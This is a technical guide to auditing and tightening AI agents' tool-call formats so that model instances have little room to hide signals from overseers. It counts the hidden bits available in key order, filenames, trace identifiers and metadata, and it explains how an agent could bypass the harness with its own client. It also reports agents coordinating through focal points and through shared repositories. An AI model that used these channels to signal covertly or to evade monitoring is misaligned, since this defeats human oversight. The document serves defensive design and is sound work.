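# Designing AI tool-call and action formats that leave little room for hidden signals

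## How a tool call can carry a hidden signal

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software by making tool calls. A tool call is a structured message that names a tool, such as a calendar or a file store, and supplies its arguments. Most formats for these messages accept many versions of the same request. Two arguments can come in either order, a time can include or omit seconds, and an optional field can be present or absent. The tool does the same job each time, but the model's choice of version can carry information to anyone who later sees the message. Security researchers call such a path a covert channel because it carries information although nobody meant it for communication.

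AI safety researchers worry that one running copy of a model could use a channel like this to pass information to another copy without the people and programs that supervise both noticing. Supervisors can search the traffic for signals, but this is hard when every message looks valid. Designers can also write formats that allow only one way to write each action. To do that, they need to know how many different messages the model could send that would do the job equally well.

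### From model output to action

A language model only produces text. When part of that text follows an agreed format, the software around the model treats it as a tool call. In the account that Anthropic's *How tool use works* gives, the model never runs anything on its own: it emits a structured request, the application's code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The ordinary software that does this work is the harness. With a tool for booking meeting rooms, the model might emit

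`{"name": "book_room", "arguments": {"room": "B", "start": "14:00"}}`

and the harness would parse the text, pass the two arguments to the calendar program, append the outcome to the conversation and run the model again. In Anthropic's version of this loop, each new request contains the earlier messages and the model's own responses. The call therefore stays in view of whatever model carries the conversation on.

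Many harnesses hand calls to programs that other parties run. Under the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for this, a client on the harness's side sends the call to a server, which executes it. The protocol's specification page, *Tools* (2026), recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before sending them and log tool usage for audits. It also lets a server choose arguments to be copied into network headers, where machines along the route can read them. OpenTelemetry, a standard for recording what software does, defines log fields for a tool call's arguments and result.

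A single booking can leave traces in the conversation, a log, the returned result and the calendar, where room B now shows as taken at two o'clock. A second agent that reads any of these could receive a hidden signal, but how much it can learn depends on which trace it reads. The calendar shows the room and the hour, while a log that keeps the raw text also shows the order of the arguments.

### Lampson's bill

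The problem is older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program (the "service") on confidential data and be sure that the program's owner would not learn the data. Blocking files and messages is not enough, because the owner has to receive a copy of the bill, and the program can hide data in the amount. In an example from a computer science page at UNC, the true charge is $100, the customer's income is $53,000, and the bill comes to $100.53.

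Lampson thought that suitably restricting the form of bills could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. The main one is masking, in which the customer determines what goes into the channel. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer works out the bill, and the service may only accept or refuse it, much as with an industrial purchase order. Where masking takes too many resources, Lampson's less demanding alternative is to accept some leakage and bound the channel's capacity, the most information it can carry reliably.

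Lampson classed the bill among "legitimate channels" and used "covert" only for side effects such as the load a program puts on the machine. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, applies Lampson's example to AI agents and also treats the amount on the bill as a covert channel. This broader sense suits tool calls better because a tool call, like the bill, has to get through, and any hidden signal would be in details that its legitimate reader doesn't need.

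Schroeder de Witt also considers a customer who cannot compute the bill or check it exactly, and can only see whether it looks plausible. This is closer to the situation of someone supervising an agent, since people generally give a task to a model because no simple program could work out the right action. The customer can then only put an upper limit on the leak, equal to the capacity of the channel times the number of messages. Even a low limit may not be safe, because Schroeder de Witt argues that one well-chosen bit can be enough to do serious harm.

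### Slack, and how to count it

A format's slack is the freedom it leaves the sender beyond what the intended action requires. If the user asked for room B at two o'clock, the request fixes "B" and "14:00", so the slack is everything else the model could vary in the call.

Slack can be measured in bits. If the sender can choose freely among N equally acceptable forms of a message, and the receiver can tell them apart, the choice carries up to log₂ N bits, because singling out one of 2ᵏ possibilities takes k yes-or-no answers. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gets the same figure from information theory. The information an output reveals about an input is the output's entropy (its average unpredictability, in bits) minus the part that is noise. Without noise, the output reveals its full entropy, which is greatest when all reachable outputs are equally likely and then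 equals log₂ of their number.

A tool call that can be written in two acceptable forms can carry 1 hidden bit. Eight forms give 3 bits, and a thousand give just under 10. Independent choices multiply the number of forms, so their bits add. For example, a two-way choice and an eight-way choice in the same call make sixteen forms, or 4 bits. A hundred such calls could carry 400 bits, about fifty characters of plain text. Because capacity grows with the logarithm of the number of forms, cutting a thousand forms to five hundred removes only 1 bit, and the capacity reaches zero only when one form is left.

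The count is an upper bound. A sender with fixed habits uses less than the full amount, and so does a pair whose receiver sees only part of the message. Slack is not a sign of misconduct, because an honest model's calls vary too. The count is useful because it holds for any code the two sides might adopt, including codes that no reviewer has thought of.

Slack comes in two kinds, and they need different remedies. Syntactic slack is the freedom to write the same action in different ways. The calendar program looks up "room" and "start" by name, so either order produces the same booking, and the choice of order can carry 1 bit. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026), which describes a filter for agents' outgoing traffic, lists the ordering of structured fields among the carriers that have no legitimate use. The filter can therefore put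 the fields in the same order every time, whatever the message is for.

Semantic slack is the freedom to choose among different actions that would all serve the task. If the user asks for any free room at two o'clock and four rooms would do, the model's choice can carry up to 2 bits. Standardizing the text of the call cannot remove them, because booking room A is a different action from booking room C. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs AI agents, lists an agent's choice among several legitimate summaries as a channel it does not expect to eliminate completely. *Faramesh* (2026) makes the same distinction for access control. It describes a system that converts every action an agent proposes into a standard representation before deciding whether to allow it. The conversion merges different ways of expressing the same action, but it does not resolve ambiguity in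 an underspecified request, such as the one for any free room.

Whether two tool calls are the same action written differently or two different actions depends on the tool as well as the text. If a calendar tool discards seconds, 14:00:00 and 14:00:37 produce the same booking. If it stores them, they produce different bookings, although the difference doesn't matter to anyone attending the meeting. A reviewer has to find out what the tool does with each field before deciding which kind of variation the field allows.

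### Sender, receiver and observer

A threat model states who might misuse a system and what they can do. The one used here has three roles. The sending instance is one run of a model that holds information it should not pass on, and it can emit any call the harness will accept. The receiving instance is another run, of the same model or a different one and perhaps much later, that sees some trace of the call. The observer is a person or program between them that knows the format and can read every call, but does not know what conventions the two instances may share. The threat model assumes that the harness is trustworthy and, as a precaution, that the two instances cooperate, though those of any particular system may not.

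The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described this arrangement in 1983 as the Prisoners' Problem. As Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) recount in *On The Limits of Steganography*, two prisoners want to plan an escape, but all their messages pass through a warden, so they must hide the plan in innocent-looking text. Simmons had arms control in mind. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, say, the number of missiles without revealing their locations. Each side therefore had to study how the other's equipment might secretly send more than the permitted report. An agent's tool call poses much the same problem because the message is required but its source is not fully trusted.

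The prisoners in the classic version share a secret key. Two instances of a model may never have had a chance to agree on anything, but research on focal points suggests that this gives the observer only limited protection. A focal point is an option that stands out so plainly that people pick it without consulting each other. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) give the example of two players who must each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if they match. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs match, yet people often converge on 1, 50 or 100. They found that, across more than twenty language models, models often coordinate as well as people or better, though they do badly where the obvious choice depends on subtle cultural context. Models from the same family agree more than models from different families.

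Copies of a model have the same weights, so mostly the same things stand out to them. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and models open-ended prompts, such as "name a city". When matching earned a reward, independent copies of one model gave the same answer 72 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for people. Copies also matched more often than people when matching earned no reward, and even when the reward was for giving different answers (27 percent compared with 4 percent).

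Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, moved from matching answers to passing information. Copies of a model took a quiz with some of the answers missing from their notes, and could read one another's posts on a shared wiki only by guessing a page's exact title. The rules forbade sharing answers. Averaged over five models, copies obtained and used a missing answer in 17 percent of opportunities with two copies running and 56 percent with 128. Results in the largest groups ranged from 13 to 93 percent, and groups that mixed two models did worse than each model's own results would suggest.

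These results undercut the assumption that separate runs with no shared history have nothing in common that they could use to coordinate. They don't prove that copies share a complete code for reading signals from argument order or room choices. Meeting at an obvious page title is an easier task, and Tan and colleagues cite other work in which agreement weakened when the target was one exact scheme for hiding messages. An outsider also cannot easily list what the runs have in common. Schroeder de Witt argues that an observer who cannot rerun the training generally cannot predict or reproduce the conventions that arise in it.

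A hidden signal also needs traces that one agent leaves and another reads, and real deployments have already produced these. Tan and colleagues describe two incidents from 2026. In one, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other used an internal package repository as a message board. In the other, agents made about 17,000 edits to a public wiki. The incidents show that instances can be in contact while their developers believe they are separate, though they aren't evidence of hidden coding, since the traces were shared notes.

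### Wardens and minimal requisite fidelity

The observer, or warden, can be passive or active. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) describes passive wardens as monitoring traffic without influencing it, for instance by statistical analysis, to detect hidden communication. An active warden rewrites what passes through. Anderson and Petitcolas give the example of twentieth-century postal censors, who deleted lovers' X's from letters, shifted the hands of watches in shipments and rephrased telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", which drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?"

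A passive warden has to tell a signal apart from ordinary variation. If every version of a call is valid and an honest model might have produced any of them, the warden has no basis for flagging any one call on its own. An active warden can remove a signal without detecting it. For example, putting every call's arguments in the same order erases any signal the order might have carried. Rewriting can also damage the legitimate message, so the warden needs a rule for how much it may change.

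*Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (Fisk, Fisk and colleagues, 2003, first presented in 2002) defines minimal requisite fidelity as the degree of fidelity that is acceptable to the end user and still destructive to covert communication. An active warden applies this by keeping only the precision that the legitimate user needs. If people book rooms to the minute, the seconds in a start time are unnecessary, but their sixty possible values can carry nearly 6 bits of hidden data. The warden sets the seconds to zero, or the designer leaves them out of the format.

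The idea works best on what Fisk and colleagues call structured carriers, formats whose parts have objectively defined meanings. Their example was TCP/IP, the protocols that move data across the internet. An image has no specification for which pixels matter. That depends on what people can perceive, so a warden can only add noise and hope it drowns out the signal without spoiling the picture. Noise would ruin a structured message, where one wrong character can change the action or make the call fail. But the format's strict rules also let a warden work out, field by field, which variations have no effect. The project's page at Los Alamos National Laboratory (2001) claims "high assurance" that a warden can completely eliminate any covert channel in such a carrier. The published abstract claims this only for "certain" channels, which is the safer reading for tool calls, given semantic slack.

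Like images, prose is hard to clear of hidden signals, because no fixed rules define when two sentences mean the same thing, and any rewrite still involves a choice of wording. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, found that frontier agents can form covert channels without being taught to, and that rewriting their prose did not reliably prevent it. A tool call with a free-text argument has the same problem, even if the rest of its format is strict.

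*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) applies the same principle to messages between agents. A program cut each message down to only the fields that the legitimate receiver used, which left sixteen accepted routes and one string for rejection. Recovery of a hidden bit then fell to chance. That test measured what a message carried beyond the route it named. The program passed on every choice of route unchanged, including wrong ones, so the agent kept any freedom it had in choosing among the routes.

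## Listing the free choices in a tool call and counting their bits

An audit of a tool-call format starts with one real request, captured as it leaves the harness (the software around the model). The tool's documentation covers only the arguments, but the harness may have added most of the message. For each field in the request, the reviewer asks who sets the value, because a model cannot signal through something it doesn't control, and who can see the value later, because a signal works only if someone can read it. The reviewer then counts how many accepted forms would have had the same effect and converts that count to bits.

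The worked example uses the 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP messages use JSON, a text notation for lists and named values.

### A request to save a report

A tool named `save_report` files a finished report in a company's document store. It takes a filename, a folder, a format, a whole-number priority, a list of four tags and an optional note, which may be null, JSON's marker for "no value".

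Suppose a user asks an agent to save the third-quarter sales report as a PDF in the finance folder, with priority 3 and the tags sales, q3, europe and draft. The user doesn't mention a filename or a note. The harness might then send this over the web protocol HTTP:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
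Mcp-Name: save_report

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "save_report",
    "arguments": {
      "filename": "q3sales1",
      "folder": "finance",
      "format": "pdf",
      "priority": 3,
      "tags": ["sales", "q3", "europe", "draft"],
      "note": null
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
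        {"name": "office-agent", "version": "1.0"},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "traceparent":
        "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The lines above the gap are headers, and the JSON object below it is the body. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them on its own initiative. In an ordinary harness, though, the model supplies only the tool's name and the contents of `arguments`. The harness's MCP client library writes the rest.

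The tool's name can be a free choice too. If two connected servers each offered a tool that could save this report, choosing between them would add 1 bit of semantic slack. Here only one tool can save it, so the name adds no bits.

### What the client software fills in

The `jsonrpc` and `method` fields leave no choice, because their values are the same in every MCP tool call. The request id, which is used to match a response to its request, is much freer. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* page requires only that it be a string or an integer and differ from the ids of the sender's other unanswered requests. A client that could pick any number below 100 million would have 26.6 bits of slack, and a long string would give it more. The server must repeat the id in its response, and a Go package listed on pkg.go.dev defines a telemetry field for recording it. If a library numbers its requests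 1, 2, 3 and so on, the id has no slack.

The order of the keys is also a free choice, because it has no meaning in a JSON object. One sample request on the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* page puts `_meta` last, and another puts it first. A set of n keys has n! possible orders (n × (n−1) × … × 1). Excluding the arguments, the request above has four keys at the top level, three in `params`, four in `_meta` and two in `clientInfo`. That makes 4! × 3! × 4! × 2! = 6,912 orders, or 12.8 bits.

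A library usually writes its keys in the same order every time. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Migration Guide* for the official Python library, version 1 put `method` before `jsonrpc` and version 2 puts it after. A receiver could use this order to infer which version is running, but could not learn anything from it about the model's choices.

The `_meta` object is the most open part of the request. It must contain the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and it should normally identify the client. It may also contain a log level, a progress token that the server repeats in its progress messages, and keys defined by software vendors. The Model Context Protocol schema therefore allows any keys with any values, so the number of possible forms has no limit. The standard fields also leave free choices, because the client can add a title, a description, icons and a web address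 to its name, and the protocol does not verify any of them.

The July revision also gives clients this freedom more often. Clients used to send their version, name and capabilities once, on connecting, but now send them with every request, according to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Servers must treat each request independently, so nothing in the protocol would make a server notice if a client's description changed between calls.

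In practice, the official Python library narrows this by setting the version, client identity and capabilities itself. Its reference page, Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types*, marks them as "SDK-managed". The library still keeps any custom `_meta` keys that the calling code supplies. Elsewhere in a message, version 2 silently drops fields that the protocol doesn't define. Dropping a field is weaker than refusing the request, because the call still succeeds and any log that kept the original bytes still contains the extra field.

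Trace identifiers need their own entry because they are long, look random and pass through several programs. Engineers use them to follow one piece of work across those programs. The `traceparent` value above contains 32 hexadecimal digits (128 bits) for the whole trace and 16 (64 bits) for the current step. Calls in the same trace share the longer number, so a client that chose both numbers could send 192 bits with the first call and 64 with each later one. Two related keys, `tracestate` and `baggage`, can hold further values.

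Many programs can read these identifiers. With the new standard key names, a trace can follow a tool call through the client library and the server to whatever the server calls next. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* page, the official Ruby library also passes the trace keys unchanged to the tool's own code. The Python library adds `traceparent` automatically if the application has set up tracing, and has no public switch to turn this off. The tracing software normally generates the identifiers, so the model doesn't choose them.

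The headers repeat parts of the body for machines along the route. The values of the three MCP headers must match the body, so they add no slack (a later section deals with headers that disagree). The capitalization of the header names can still vary, because HTTP ignores it. The three names have 34 letters in total, which gives 34 bits under HTTP/1.1. HTTP/2 removes this freedom by requiring lowercase names.

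Each argument that a server marks for copying gets its own header. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, presents this as an advantage because a gateway can apply rules to the method, the tool and the marked arguments before reading the body. For an audit, it also means that more parties can observe the model's choices. If the definition of `save_report` marked `filename`, every gateway on the route could read the name the model had chosen. But a null argument and a missing one both produce no header, so a gateway that reads only headers can't tell them apart.

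Copying can also introduce new spellings. When a value contains characters that a header can't safely hold, the client must write it in Base64, an encoding that uses only plain characters. Servers decode such values before comparing them with the body. If a client encoded a value that didn't need Base64, it would still pass the comparison, so each copied value potentially has two accepted forms.

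### Counting the model's own choices

The user's request determines the folder, the format, the priority and which tags to use. Suppose the tool files the report without a note when `note` is missing, null or an empty string, and the order of the tags has no meaning. A reviewer would have to check the tool to confirm both.

The order of the arguments and the form of the empty note have to be counted together, because leaving the note out also leaves one key fewer to arrange:

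- If the note is missing, the other five keys can stand in 5! = 120 orders.
- If it is null, there are six keys and 6! = 720 orders.
- If it is an empty string, there are again 720 orders.

The total is 1,560 layouts, or 10.6 bits.

The bits for two choices can be added only when the number of options for one stays the same whatever the sender does with the other. Here it changes, because six keys have 720 orders, but leaving out the note leaves five keys, which have only 120. Adding 9.5 bits for the 720 orders to 1.6 bits for the note's three forms gives 11.1 bits, which corresponds to 720 × 3 = 2,160 layouts, 600 of which don't exist. When the number of options changes, the reviewer has to add up the forms case by case and take the logarithm at the end.

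Here the shortcut overstates the slack by only half a bit, but the error grows with the number of optional fields. Take a tool with five required arguments and five optional ones, each of which can be missing or null. If j of the optional arguments are present as null, there are C(5, j) ways to pick them and (5 + j)! orders for all the keys. Summing over j from 0 to 5 gives 5,900,520 layouts, or 22.5 bits. The shortcut multiplies 10! orders by 2⁵ combinations of missing and null, which gives 26.8 bits, 4.3 too many.

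An overstated figure is still a safe upper bound, but it can mislead a designer who is deciding what to fix first, because the benefit of a fix depends on what is already in place. If `save_report` requires an empty note to be null, 720 layouts remain and the rule removes 1.1 bits. If it requires an empty note to be omitted, only 120 layouts remain and the rule removes 3.7 bits, because there is one fewer key to order. Once the key order is fixed, the two rules are equally good, since each leaves exactly one layout.

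The remaining choices don't affect one another, so their counts can be multiplied. Four different tags can stand in 4! = 24 orders, worth 4.6 bits. The priority can appear as `3`, `3.0` or `3e0` (3 × 10⁰), worth 1.6 bits. All three are valid JSON, and all three count as whole numbers in JSON Schema, the language in which MCP tools describe their arguments. MCP itself recommends that servers treat 42 and 42.0 as equal when they compare a header with the body. The total is now

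1,560 × 24 × 3 = 112,320 forms, or 16.8 bits,

and every one of these forms asks for the same report in the same place.

This still leaves out some spellings that have no natural limit. JSON allows any amount of white space between elements and any number of zeros after a decimal point. It also allows an escape code for an ordinary character in a string, so each letter of a filename has at least two spellings, which adds at least 8 bits for an eight-letter name. A reviewer could calculate a total by assuming a maximum message length, but it is more useful to record "no fixed limit" and remove the freedom.

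The same goes for arguments that the tool never declared. A JSON Schema that only requires the input to be an object accepts any properties, and one that lists the six arguments of `save_report` still accepts others unless it forbids them. The figure of 112,320 therefore assumes that the model sends no extra arguments.

Of the model's choices that can be counted, the filename has by far the most bits. If the tool accepts any eight characters from the 26 lowercase letters and ten digits, there are 36⁸ possible names, about 2.8 trillion, which is 41.4 bits. This is semantic slack, because a different filename produces a differently named file.

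An honest agent would use only a small part of that range, since it would try to pick a name that describes the report. If about a thousand names looked natural, a sender trying to avoid attention would have around 10 bits instead of 41. The audit should still record the full 41 bits, because the tool accepts every name in the range and nobody can say exactly which ones look natural. With the filename included, the model controls about 58 bits per call, a little over seven bytes.

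### What each observer can read

Those 58 bits are available only to a reader who sees the call exactly as the model wrote it. The model's text and the client's request are separate traces, and the software between them may remove some of the variation in how the call was written. Typically the harness parses the arguments into a data structure and the client library writes them out again. This removes unusual white space and escapes, though they may survive in a stored copy of the conversation.

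Some of the other differences remain. The official Python library stores the arguments in a dictionary, which keeps its keys in the order they were added, so the model's order can reach the server unchanged. Python's standard JSON parser also reads `3` as an integer and both `3.0` and `3e0` as floating-point numbers, which reduces the three spellings to two forms. JavaScript has one ordinary number type and would write all three as `3`, so the same call can leave more slack in one programming language than in another.

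If the logging software sorts the keys and puts the numbers in one format, an agent that reads only the log can still see the order of the tags and, if the log keeps the distinction, which of the three forms the empty note took. That leaves 3 × 24 = 72 combinations, or 6.2 bits, plus the 41.4 bits of the filename. A reader who can only list the contents of the finance folder gets only the filename's 41.4 bits. If the document store also displays the tags in the order they arrived, that reader gets another 4.6 bits.

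A gateway that reads only headers can't read this call's arguments unless the server has marked some of them. Tracing systems differ in what they record. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* page, for example, lists fields for the method name and the protocol version, neither of which the model can vary in an ordinary tool call. The model can vary what goes into the log fields mentioned earlier, which hold a tool call's full arguments.

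A reviewer who doesn't know where the traces end up should use the bit count for the raw text. Logs often outlast their intended purpose, and a tidied log is safe only if no one can reach the raw original.

### When the agent writes its own client

The division between the model's fields and the client library's fields holds only if the model has to use the harness's client. Many agents can write and run programs, and a client is not hard to write. The official Python package's PyPI page advertises "a client in 10 lines". An agent that can run such a client and reach the server can fill in custom `_meta` keys. If it sends the HTTP request without the library, it also controls the request id, the trace identifiers, the key order and the capitalization of header names.

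The server is unlikely to reject a request from a home-made client. It checks that the required fields are present and that the headers match the body, and such a client can meet both conditions. The client's name offers no protection, because any program can use the name `office-agent`. MCP's documentation warns servers not to base security decisions on the name.

Whether this matters for a given system depends on the agent's permissions. The reviewer should check whether code that the agent runs can connect to the server and obtain the necessary credentials. Local servers need particular care. MCP lets a client start a server as a program on the same machine and exchange messages with it over standard input and output. The server should then get its credentials from the environment, the settings that the operating system passes to a program. Code that the agent runs under the same account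 may also be able to read those credentials.

The audit can leave the client library's fields in the library's column only if the harness keeps the credentials and blocks other connections, so that the agent can't reach the server directly. Otherwise, the audit has to treat the whole request as written by the model, and the finite entries alone rise from about 58 bits to almost 300 for the first call in a trace.

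### The table of freedoms

The table lists the results for `save_report`. Each bit count is an upper limit for one call and a reader who sees everything. The "controller" column assumes that the model must use the harness's client. Later sections explain the remedies.

| Freedom | Controller | Observers | Bits per call | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arguments and form of the empty note | Model | Server, readers of raw logs | 10.6 | One key order and one form for an empty note |
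| Order of the four tags | Model | Server, readers of raw or tidied logs | 4.6 | Sort the tags |
| Spelling of the priority | Model | Readers of the raw call | 1.6 for three spellings | One spelling per number |
| White space and string escapes | Model | Readers of the model's original text | No fixed limit | Rewrite in one standard form |
| Undeclared arguments | Model | Server, readers of raw logs | No fixed limit | Strict schema |
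| Filename | Model | Anyone who can list the folder | 41.4 | Let the harness assign the name |
| Order of keys outside the arguments | Client library | Server, readers of raw logs | 12.8 | One key order |
| Request id | Client library | Server, readers of traces and responses | No fixed limit | Number requests in sequence |
| Client description and custom `_meta` keys | Client library | Server, readers of raw logs | No fixed limit | Fixed values and no custom keys |
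| Trace identifiers in `traceparent` | Tracing software | Server, tool code, later services | 192 for the first call in a trace, then 64 | Generate them where the model has no access |
| Capitals in the three MCP header names | Client library | Gateways, server | 34 under HTTP/1.1 | Write all names in small letters |

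## Writing a strict schema

The audit of `save_report` found about 58 bits per call under the model's control, plus several freedoms with no fixed limit. The first place to cut them is the schema, the description of allowed arguments that the tool's author publishes. A first version often describes only what a normal call looks like:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "filename": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[a-z0-9]{8}$"},
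    "folder":   {"type": "string"},
    "format":   {"type": "string"},
    "priority": {"type": "integer"},
    "tags":     {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}},
    "note":     {"type": ["string", "null"]}
  },
  "required": ["filename", "folder", "format", "priority", "tags"]
}
```

### Tightening the schema

The first step is to delete fields, because a deleted field needs no further rules. The note is the obvious one to delete here. Deleting it saves 3.7 bits, as much as requiring empty notes to be left out, and also stops the model from attaching free text to a file. But users who want a note can't have one. Suppose the finance team uses notes, so the field stays.

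The next step is to close the object with `"additionalProperties": false`, which makes a validator (a program that checks a call against the schema) reject any argument that the schema doesn't declare. Without this line, a model could add any number of extra arguments and hide signals in them. Each nested object needs its own copy of the line. This strictness makes upgrades less flexible, since a newer client that sends an extra field gets an error from an older server that would otherwise have ignored it.

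Optional fields should become required. For the note, this removes only 0.1 bits, because null and an empty string both still mean "no note" and 1,440 of the 1,560 argument layouts remain. Banning the empty string halves the number of layouts and removes another full bit. Requiring a field also forces the model to supply a value when it has none, and OpenAI warns in its guide to strict mode that a model may invent values when the input doesn't fit the schema. Allowing null lets the model indicate that it has no value, but an agent could still choose text instead and add a note that nobody asked for.

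Short lists of allowed values, called enums, can replace most strings. If the document store ignored capitalization, "finance" would have 2⁷ = 128 accepted spellings, which could carry 7 bits. An enum that allowed only one spelling would remove that capacity. But an enum may leave out a valid answer. A new folder requires a new schema, and a report that belongs in none of the listed folders ends up in a wrong one. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) describes the same problem for a list of ten tool names, where the option most likely to be lost is calling no tool. The strict version of `save_report` therefore includes a folder called "unfiled".

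Limits on numbers and lengths matter when the user leaves a value open. An unlimited integer can carry any number of bits, but a priority from 1 to 5 carries at most about 2.3 bits. Length limits are much less effective for free text, since a note of up to 200 printable ASCII characters can still carry about 1,314 bits. They also prevent users from writing long notes. The server should refuse an overlong note rather than silently cut what the user wanted to record.

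An alias is a second name for something that already has one, such as `directory` for `folder` or "doc" for "docx". Each pair can carry at most 1 hidden bit. Tool authors usually keep aliases so that old clients still work. Removing them means updating those clients or leaving the old names in a separate version of the tool that agents can't call.

Finally, the harness should fill in whatever it already knows. If the user had picked the folder and format from a menu, the harness could copy both and leave them out of the model's schema. The model then couldn't correct them if, for example, the user changed the folder later in the conversation. The harness could also assign the filename, but a later section discusses the questions that raises, so `filename` stays in the schema for now.

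The strict schema looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "filename": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[a-z0-9]{8}$"},
    "folder":   {"type": "string",
                 "enum": ["finance", "legal", "sales", "unfiled"]},
    "format":   {"type": "string", "enum": ["pdf", "docx"]},
    "priority": {"type": "integer", "enum": [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]},
    "tags":     {"type": "array",
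                 "items": {"type": "string",
                   "enum": ["draft", "europe", "final", "q1",
                            "q2", "q3", "q4", "sales"]},
                 "minItems": 4, "maxItems": 4, "uniqueItems": true},
    "note":     {"type": ["string", "null"],
                 "minLength": 1, "maxLength": 200}
  },
  "required": ["filename", "folder", "format",
               "priority", "tags", "note"],
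  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

### A valid call can still take many forms

How much room for hidden signals this schema removes depends on where it is enforced. A server can check each finished call with a validator, or the model's provider can use the schema to restrict what the model can write. The table compares the two approaches for the same request as before, with no note. The last column assumes a decoder that supports every rule in the schema, writes keys in schema order and allows only the listed spelling of each enum value.

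| Freedom | Loose schema | Strict schema, checked afterwards | Strict schema, enforced during writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared arguments | No fixed limit | 0 | 0 |
| Order of arguments and form of the empty note | 10.6 bits | 9.5 bits | 0 |
| Order of the four tags | 4.6 bits | 4.6 bits | 4.6 bits |
| Spelling of the priority | 1.6 bits | 1.6 bits | 0 |
| White space and string escapes | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | Depends on the decoder |
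| Filename | 41.4 bits | 41.4 bits | 41.4 bits |
| Total of the countable entries | 58.1 bits | 57.0 bits | 45.9 bits |

When the strict schema is used to check finished calls, it rejects undeclared arguments but removes only 1.1 of the countable bits, because validators compare parsed values rather than the original text. They normally ignore key order, and `3`, `3.0` and `3e0` all match an enum that contains 3. The parser also decodes any escapes in strings before the validator checks them.

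Neither kind of enforcement restricts the order of the tags, because JSON Schema has no keyword that requires a list to be sorted. A designer could replace the list with one true-or-false field per tag, which would work for eight tags but would be clumsy for hundreds. The next section removes the remaining ways to write the same action by accepting only one byte string for each action.

### Constrained decoding

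Providers enforce schemas during writing through constrained decoding. A model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and normally it can pick any token in its vocabulary at any point. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains how a schema narrows that choice:

1. Before the model starts, software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every permitted output.
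2. The model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, as usual.
3. The decoder works out which tokens could come next under the grammar and sets the probability of all the others to zero.
4. The decoder scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks a token.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the output is complete.

Each permitted token t ends up with probability P(t)/Z, where P(t) is the probability the model gave it and Z is the total probability of all permitted tokens. Suppose the model is about to write the folder name and gives 0.6 to a token that begins "finance", 0.1 to one that begins "legal" and 0.3 to tokens that fit none of the four folders. Then Z is 0.7, and the two permitted tokens rise to 0.86 and 0.14.

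Once the model has written "fin", the grammar permits only the rest of "finance", so the model has no choice until the next field. Where the grammar permits several continuations, the model chooses freely among them. A loose schema produces a loose grammar, so constrained decoding leaves the model more of these choices.

It also covers only calls that the model writes through the provider's decoder. An agent that writes its own client, as the previous section described, bypasses it, so the server still needs a validator. The harness needs one too, because both OpenAI and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* warn that a refusal or a token limit can leave output that doesn't match the schema.

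### The strict modes of three providers

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer constrained output, but their rules differ. The Google column is based on Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025), which covers structured responses in general, so designers should test tool calls separately.

| Rule | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared fields | Schema must forbid them | Schema can forbid them | Schema must forbid them |
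| Optional fields | Not allowed, but a required field may be null | Null supported | Allowed, up to 24 per request |
| Key order | Same as in the schema | Same as in the schema, from Gemini 2.5 on | Required fields first, then optional ones, each group in schema order |
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Supported | Supported | Not supported |
| White space | No compact form to rely on | No compact form to rely on | No compact form to rely on |

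Anthropic's strict mode doesn't support minimum or maximum values for numbers, so the examples in *Strict tool use* list the permitted integers instead, as the strict `save_report` does for the priority. The mode doesn't support minimum or maximum string lengths either, so the harness has to check the note's length. Until the harness rejects empty strings, the choice between an empty string and null can carry 1 hidden bit.

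Anthropic also doesn't guarantee the capitalization of enum values. The model may return "Conversation Topic 3" where the schema has "Conversation topic 3". The change is usually in the first letter of a word after a space. Anthropic advises developers to ignore capitalization when comparing values. That keeps the tool working but accepts both versions, so the harness should also replace the model's version with the schema's. Single lowercase words such as "finance" make the problem less likely.

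Anthropic allows at most 20 strict tools per request and suggests reserving strict mode for tools where errors cause real problems. That is sensible for reliability, but a sender looking for a hidden channel would use whichever tool has the loosest schema. An agent with more than 20 tools needs either fewer tools or another form of protection for those that aren't strict.

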